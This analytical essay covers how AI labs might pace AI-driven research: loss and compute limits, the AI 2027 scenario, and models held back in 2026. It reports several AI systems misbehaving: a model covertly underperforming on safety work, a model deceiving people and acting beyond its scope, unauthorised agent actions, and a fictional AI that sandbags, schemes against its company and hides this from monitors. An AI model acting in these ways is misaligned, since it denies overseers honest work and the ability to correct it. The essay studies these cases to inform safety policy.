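METR's tests of public models suggest which parts of research AI can speed up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving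 on these tasks too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Google DeepMind has given the most sceptical account of how much AI speeds up its own research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November.

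The two statements could both be true. AI might do much of the work behind each gain while gains come no faster than before, because they have become harder to find. The October statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it draws on measurements.

#### Measuring the loop from inside

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing three measurements: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out the methods so that other labs can copy them. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that leading means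 making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take. The 26% figure is a better guide to who controls the research than the 80% figure for code, though Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

In the earlier *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended randomised trials of how much AI helps employees, alongside surveys and tests on research tasks. Trials would help with the uncertainty about productivity because they depend much less on what people believe about their own speed. Davidson also advised labs to have outside oversight and information security in place by the time the warning signs appear.

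### Can AI do the safety research?

Slowing down is supposed to give safety research time to catch up. At a company where AI does most of the engineering, AI will probably do much of the safety research as well.

Anthropic tested handing research to AI on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Most safety questions have no such score. For instance, nobody can automatically check whether a model that behaves well in tests will also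 behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

The agents also have to put real effort into the research they are given. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety work and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities work. It did not disclose that its work on the safety versions was worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

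Astra completed about three-eighths less safety work. The false conclusions that follow from the lost output may do more harm than the loss itself. As an example with invented figures, suppose a safety team has an agent try 100 ideas. With full effort, 16 would succeed, but the agent gets only 10 to work. The team will probably drop the other six as failures, and may steer later research away from them.

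OpenAI found that the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so it is not evidence of a plan to keep AI unsafe. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would make most people hesitate, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A team can work around a refusal, for example by doing the task itself, but it can't work around underperformance it doesn't know about, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. OpenAI did not find exactly why the gap grew during reinforcement learning, so it is hard to predict whether the next model will do the same.

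A lab could give safety work to an older model that shows no gap, though that model would be less capable. It could also mix in tasks whose answers it already knows, or give the same task under both framings and compare the results. These checks work best where a good answer is easy to recognise, because on an open question a half-hearted attempt can look the same as a real attempt that failed. A company that delays its next model by six weeks and leaves the safety research to the current one may therefore get much less than six weeks of progress, unless its own researchers do or check the parts that need judgement.

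### A limit on pretraining loss

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Any limit on the pace of research has to apply to something measurable. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as the measure.

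Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. For a passage of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0, and a perplexity of 8 gives ln 8, or about 2.08.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of company code kept out of training. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased November model 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

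There isn't much time to agree on the first limit. The trend line Cotra and Denain fitted to the 2026 models falls by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the pre-2026 rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half. The sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

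Loss has advantages as an early warning. It summarises broad ability in one number, hits a ceiling more slowly than most benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. A company could therefore stop while the model can still do relatively little.

Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss per token is ln 16, or 2.77. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its average loss per token is ln 4, or 1.39. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover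 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build such a set fairly easily.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

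Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which now provides much of a model's capability. The figures below are from Kaplan's article, as reproduced by 机器之心. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
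| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets gained more than 10 points with almost no change in loss. A rule against a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. These results show that a limit on loss alone would not work. But Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and had listed advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses.

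Kaplan's next objection is that companies could make loss look worse than it should without weakening the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but subtler changes might have innocent explanations. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so making it worse does a company almost no harm. To get a lower capability score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a subtle change to the loss.

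One objection to capping pretraining is that it could make models less safe. A company that can't train a better base model would put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller one. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent models in Anthropic's automated alignment tests, those with larger base models showed less misaligned behaviour. Their scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

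Four models from one company are thin evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so its low score may partly reflect better behaviour when it recognised that it was being tested. Kaplan also concedes the opposite risk, that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. He replies that better pretraining improves the monitors too, though that doesn't help with reasoning the model never wrote down.

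The two scientists worry about different failures. A cap on loss would help preserve readable reasoning but push companies towards more reward-driven training, while a limit on overall capability would let each company choose its own mix. The choice between these limits depends on how the two risks compare at equal capability, and neither company has published a direct comparison.

### What else a speed limit could cover

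Training compute used to be the standard way to identify frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and 机器之心 both report that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned of a similar problem when reasoning models first drew effort away from larger training runs. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more models until better algorithms make that number obsolete too.

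A limit on how a company divides its compute would stay useful longer than a limit on the compute used in each training run, because researchers will need chips for experiments however efficient the final training becomes. Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An inspector can count chips, but it is harder to find out what they are used for, and a company could describe the same experiment as either capability or safety research.

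| Limit on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | Warns before the model becomes an agent | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Compute per training run | Fairly easy to verify | Better algorithms get around it |
| Compute for capability research | Still applies as algorithms improve | Depends on how companies label their work |
| Capability index | Includes gains from every stage of training | Available late, and a model can underperform |
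| Share of research that AI leads | Acts on the feedback loop directly | Hard to define, and mostly self-reported |

Capability indices come closest to measuring what people care about, but a company gets the score only after it has built the model. The results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Kaplan's comparison ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the gap between the companies is partly due to the difference in setup. After GPT-6 Astra, testers also have to consider that a model may perform below its ability.

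Limiting the share of research that AI leads would address recursive self-improvement most directly. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. But a company could satisfy the limit on paper by having an employee approve each of Claude's decisions after a few seconds' thought. The limit would therefore also require measuring how often reviewers change or reject what the AI proposes.

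Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models. This combination seems better than any single limit, but it needs a rule for when the measures disagree, and companies will tend to prefer whichever measure lets them continue.

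A waiting period avoids some of these problems because the only capability judgment it requires is whether a model advances the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using such a model in research adds a fixed delay to each cycle of using one model to develop the next. If a company normally produced and adopted a new model every eight weeks (an invented figure), the wait would make each cycle 25% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it, and however fast research became, the company could produce no more than 26 generations a year. The rule has little effect now, but it would have much more if AI greatly accelerated research, which is the situation people fear most, provided the company kept the rule.

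Each of these limits lets a company accumulate something it can use later. Larsen and colleagues worry most about unused algorithms under a cap on loss, since a rival could steal them or the company could use them all at once when the cap ends. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a company could get about 2.4 times as much from the same compute after a six-month cap. They still favour the cap because the delay is useful even if some of the progress is recovered later, but they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. Without that further limit, a developer should raise the cap in small steps and test a model at each one, because it could otherwise recover much of the delayed progress in a single training run.

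## Holding back a model or returning to an older one

A warning sign may appear only after a company has trained a model and come to depend on it. The company can then carry on with extra precautions, freeze the model while people investigate, or go back to an older one and build its successor differently. The most detailed account of this choice is a work of fiction.

### The fork in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is designing its own successor. Training rewarded Agent-4 mostly for completing difficult tasks and only a little for honesty, so it pursues success and treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles. It plans to make the successor serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

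OpenBrain finds signs of this, but no proof. Agent-3, the previous model, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that the copies without noise were underperforming on purpose. Interpretability tools also show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But part of its job is alignment research, which requires thinking about both, and strange results are common in AI work.

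Evidence like this can matter a lot without settling anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety team initially gave a 20% chance that Agent-4 was misaligned, and that such a set of anomalies would appear in 60% of misaligned models and 15% of sound ones. The chance is now

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%.

The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a transparent system, even if it is less capable. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide. Worried researchers tell the committee that the project now depends on a model that may be working against them. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would end America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates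 a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits its written rules and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away. The model's aims haven't changed, but it is now more careful. The compromise has therefore removed the evidence of the problem, much as penalizing a model's written reasoning can stop it from admitting that it cheats without stopping the cheating. By November, Agent-4's successor is in use and DeepCent is three months behind instead of two.

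Well before the vote, OpenBrain had made it difficult to hold back Agent-4 or return to an older model. Agent-4 ran much of the company's daily work and its cybersecurity, and only about ten human alignment researchers had access to the project.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-3

In the other ending, the committee slows down and OpenBrain builds a new series of models. AI still does all the coding and most of the thinking, because hundreds of leading researchers would need many years to do the same work without it. People read the experiment reports, argue about the safety cases and decide what to do next.

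The first new model, Safer-1, reasons in English. OpenBrain trains it in ways meant to keep euphemisms, hidden codes and subtle bias out of its reasoning. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can monitor it well enough to control it. Researchers then try different training environments and read the model's reasoning to find out which of the intended goals and principles it has absorbed.

They use the results to train Safer-2, which has the same architecture and better aims. One suggested change is to raise the share of compute spent on alignment training from 1% to perhaps 40%. Safer-3 is much more capable and has an advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's. People can no longer read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and each model then oversees the next.

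The 40% figure is only illustrative, but it shows how large the plan's safety tax could be. By Cotton-Barratt's measure, the tax rises from about 1% (1/99) to 67% (40/60). Capability work gets 60% of the compute instead of 99%, so the company needs 1.65 times as much total compute to make the same progress. At the earlier central estimate of algorithmic progress, that is a delay of about 3.4 months, longer than OpenBrain's lead. The delay would be shorter in the scenario because research moves much faster there than it did in 2026, but OpenBrain has just stopped using its fastest researcher.

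### Objections to the plan

One objection is that models which reason in words may never become capable enough to do the research. This was a reasonable worry in autumn 2025, when the best time horizons were about two hours and a critic of the scenario estimated that a superhuman programmer would need about 800 hours. A year later, public models had reached 27 hours, and at the pace METR measured they would reach 800 in about a year and a half. Most of this progress came from models that still write down much of their reasoning, so the objection is now weaker. However, future gains may not come from readable models, given reported changes such as Astra's loops.

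The step from Safer-2 to Safer-3 is harder to defend because people stop checking the model's reasoning themselves, which was the point of the retreat, and rely on another model's account. Even a small chance of failure at each handover adds up. If each had, to take a made-up figure, a 95% chance of preserving the right aims, five in a row would succeed only 77% of the time.

An older model can also be unsafe. In the scenario, all of Agent-4's predecessors are misaligned too, and OpenBrain gets into trouble partly by trusting Agent-3's research too much. Agent-3's advantage is that it is less able to do harm or to deceive the people checking it. A real company would likewise need to assume that its older model might be misaligned, and check its work rather than trust it.

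The happier ending also relies on luck. *AI 2027* says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, and the plan then needs alignment to be fairly easy for models that reason in words. An appendix is titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, set out what the group does recommend in December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, such as the group's Plan A. The United States would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is a much larger retreat than OpenBrain's, and a company can't carry it out alone.

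### A rule for deciding whether to retreat

Suppose a company in OpenBrain's position makes the following estimates, all invented. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI and a 10% chance of losing the race to its rival. If it retreats, the chance of losing control falls to 5%, but the chance that the rival wins rises to 40%. Count a loss of control as 1 and a rival's win as w. The expected losses are

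continue: 0.20 + 0.10w

retreat: 0.05 + 0.40w.

Retreat is better when w is below 0.5. If the rival's win is exactly half as bad as losing control, both options have an expected loss of 0.25 and the company should be indifferent. More generally, it should retreat when

w < (fall in the chance of losing control) / (rise in the chance that the rival wins).

The table below starts from the tie and changes one estimate at a time. The ranges are invented but meant to be about as wide as the disagreement between informed people. A positive number means retreat is the better choice, and 100 points is the harm from a loss of control that is sure to happen.

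| Estimate | Value at the tie | Range | Advantage of retreat across the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control if the company continues | 20% | 5% to 50% | −15 to +30 points |
| Loss of control after retreat | 5% | 1% to 15% | +4 to −10 points |
| Rival wins if the company continues | 10% | 5% to 30% | −2.5 to +10 points |
| Rival wins after retreat | 40% | 15% to 70% | +12.5 to −15 points |
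| Badness of a rival's win (w) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | +12 to −15 points |

The chance of losing control if the company continues affects the answer most. It counts in full, whereas w discounts the rival's chances, and people disagree about it more than about anything else in the table. The evidence against Agent-4 also bears on this estimate. The committee spends much of its argument on DeepCent being two months behind, but better information about Agent-4 would be more useful.

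#### Freezing the model first

A company can often get that information by briefly freezing the model before deciding whether to go back. Suppose the 20% risk comes from a 50% chance that the model is misaligned and a 40% chance that a misaligned model gets out of control. A two-week freeze raises the rival's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which adds 2.5 points to the expected loss at the tie. During the freeze, the company runs a test that never flags an aligned model. If the test catches half of misaligned models and the company returns to the older model only when it does, the expected loss is 22.5 points instead of 25. The freeze is worthwhile as long as the test catches more than a quarter of misaligned models.

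This favours the first half of the safety team's request, which was to freeze Agent-4 while they ran more tests. The case for a freeze fails if no available test can catch a quarter of misaligned models, which might well be true for a model as capable as Agent-4.

#### Which rival?

The value of w depends on who the rival is. A rival can lose control of its AI too, so its win is at least as bad as its own chance of doing so. If that chance is r, and a win in which the rival keeps control is v times as bad as a loss of control, then

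w = r + (1 − r)v.

With r at 20%, retreat is clearly better (13 points against 22) if the rival is a company whose success would otherwise be no worse than one's own, which makes v 0 and w 0.2. Continuing is slightly better (26 against 29) if the rival is a government whose victory would be half as bad as losing control, which makes w 0.6.

In 2026 an American lab's nearest competitor was usually another American lab, not a Chinese one as in *AI 2027*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a leading lab that fell back two months would probably lose the lead to another American company first. Leaders who justify continuing by the danger of an authoritarian victory should therefore treat that outcome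 as much less likely than losing first place.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He argues that a company shouldn't stop if it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly but only a 60% chance when someone else does. That is right about stopping for good, but a company that retreats temporarily may come back with a better design. If that design had a 95% chance of going well (an invented figure), retreating would still give better odds as long as the chance of a rival finishing first stayed below 43%.

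#### What the delay costs everyone else

The rule leaves out the benefits that people miss while they wait. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use a technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. In his simplest model, people should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). Jones starts with a year of life worth about 6 times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while they have just as much to lose.

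The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after less than five years, at a total risk of about 4%. People should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases, because it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

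A two-month delay, though, would reduce growth only slightly on either assumption. If growth were 10% a year, the delay would leave consumption about 1.7% lower. If losing control meant extinction, cutting that risk by 15 percentage points would be worth 0.15 × 6, or 90% of a year's consumption for every year at stake, roughly fifty times as much.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, favors less delay. It considers only the interests of people alive now, all of whom will die unless medicine improves dramatically. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many assumptions, his best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is close to what OpenBrain's safety team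 wanted. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, waiting about 20 years would be justified if it cut the risk of killing everyone by 15 percentage points.

Both works are about when society should go ahead, and neither covers what a company should do about a particular competitor. But they suggest that missed benefits are a poor reason to refuse a short delay that reduces the risk. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and a pause that doesn't reduce the risk has only downsides.

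### Models held back in 2026

Frontier labs held back models or training several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| Date | System | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | A jump in hacking ability | Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations |
| August | GPT-6 Astra | Possible critical hacking ability, and the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI paused some training and delayed release |
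| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| November | Anthropic's next model | No incident, but a higher standard for safety and security | Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic worried mainly that people would misuse Mythos Preview, so it restricted who could use the model rather than changing the model itself. Under Project Glasswing, the selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

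The restriction kept Anthropic's best model off general sale for about two months, while competitors had nothing similar. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department's order interrupted sales until 1 July.

How much the two months improved safety depends on how many flaws people repaired. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that it had reported to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger missed, but a head start helps defenders much less if they can't keep up with the reports.

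#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's delay in August affected training as well as release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already dealt with the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and a longer hold on the largest planned run. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

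OpenAI says the work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. One lasting cost is computing power for the new monitoring system, which uses about 20% as much as the model activity it checks. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

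By September, OpenAI had better test results. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause may not have contributed much to these results. It probably did more for the security of the training environment, because engineers needed the time to work on it.

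OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

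#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case to the fork in *AI 2027*, because the problem was the model's own conduct. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

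Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI gave up a model that would have been a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help. That improvement was closely related to the behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel it, because a model that carries on without asking gets more done alone but is also more likely to do something nobody authorised.

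OpenAI still gave up fairly little by returning to an older model. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers lost an upgrade but kept a recent model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenBrain would have lost far more by going back to Agent-3, which was much further behind the model it would have replaced. A company that wants to be able to go back to an older model should therefore improve its models in small steps.

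In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Five weeks after cancelling Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, OpenAI reported that Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose wrongly, since GPT-6.1 might have had the same problem in addition to its known faults. But an older model may look safer only because people haven't yet thought of the test it would fail.

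The replacement poses a similar problem. A company that keeps retraining a model until it passes may fix the fault, or may just find a version whose fault the test misses. If an unsafe version had a 20% chance of passing (again invented), there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five such versions passed, assuming independent results. Keeping some tests out of development and using them only once, on the final candidate, would reduce this risk.

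#### Anthropic's delay in November

Amodei calls Anthropic's latest delay, of six weeks, "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because research continues in the meantime, so the company can use better methods when pretraining starts. By the same modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout.

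A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished one round of pretraining might spend six weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic might be able to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them.

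Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These reassignments are probably a better sign of commitment than the six-week pause, because they are harder to pass off as part of the normal schedule.

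The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed stock and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in cryptography had spread over the weekend. At most, the rise shows that announcing a short delay need not make a company's shares fall immediately.

### What company frameworks say about pausing alone

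In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

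In its policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If only careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

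It does still promise to delay in certain situations. All of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its research staff or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
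- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise would bind a company in OpenBrain's position. The first doesn't apply because a rival two months behind will soon have a similar model. The second doesn't apply because OpenBrain has no strong evidence that DeepCent's precautions are adequate. The policy requires delay when a company has a large lead or careful rivals, but leaves the decision open in a close race, when leaders will find it hardest to stop.

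Dropping the promise could still be defensible. If a company would have broken it under pressure, the public is better off knowing that. A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations, and in the current version the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Its conduct since February fits that wording better than the fear that it would never stop. There was the training pause in the summer and the delay in November, and Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. However, all of these delays were short or partial, and Anthropic is not known to have lost its place at the frontier because of any of them.

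In his November essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is so strict that the warning from OpenBrain's safety team would not meet it, since the team claimed only that one model looked untrustworthy.

OpenAI's rules are stricter in one respect. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation can now block a model before any internal use. The committee in *AI 2027* was voting on internal use, which a rule about public release would not have covered. A blocking evaluation also spares the safety team from having to persuade leaders to stop a model that the company already relies on, because the model stays out of use until it passes.

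Competition can weaken OpenAI's rules too. Since 2025 its *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, once OpenAI has confirmed that the risks have changed. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic said the same week that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Two months later OpenAI paused some of its training without a government order.

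Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 2 December, two days after Amodei announced the latest delay, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its scaling policy as current, so the policy did not yet include the higher standard that justified the delay.

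## Why competition favours the faster design

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave themselves room to act differently when rivals are close behind or less careful. A leader who fully understands the danger and would choose the safer design without competitors can still have good reasons to choose the faster one in a race. Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem, and a small example contains most of their ideas.

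### Two labs and two designs

In this example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses either a fast design or a safe one. If both choose the same design, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they choose differently, the fast lab wins 80% of the time. Each fast lab adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which both labs lose 100. A fast lab with a safe rival therefore expects 80 − 5 = 75, and the rival expects 20 − 5 = 15. If both are fast, each expects 50 − 10 = 40.

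| One lab's expected payoff | If the rival is safe | If the rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe design | 50 | 15 |
| Fast design | 75 | 40 |

Each lab gets 25 more from the fast design than from the safe one, whatever its rival does, so both choose the fast design and get 40 each. If both had chosen the safe design, they would have got 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

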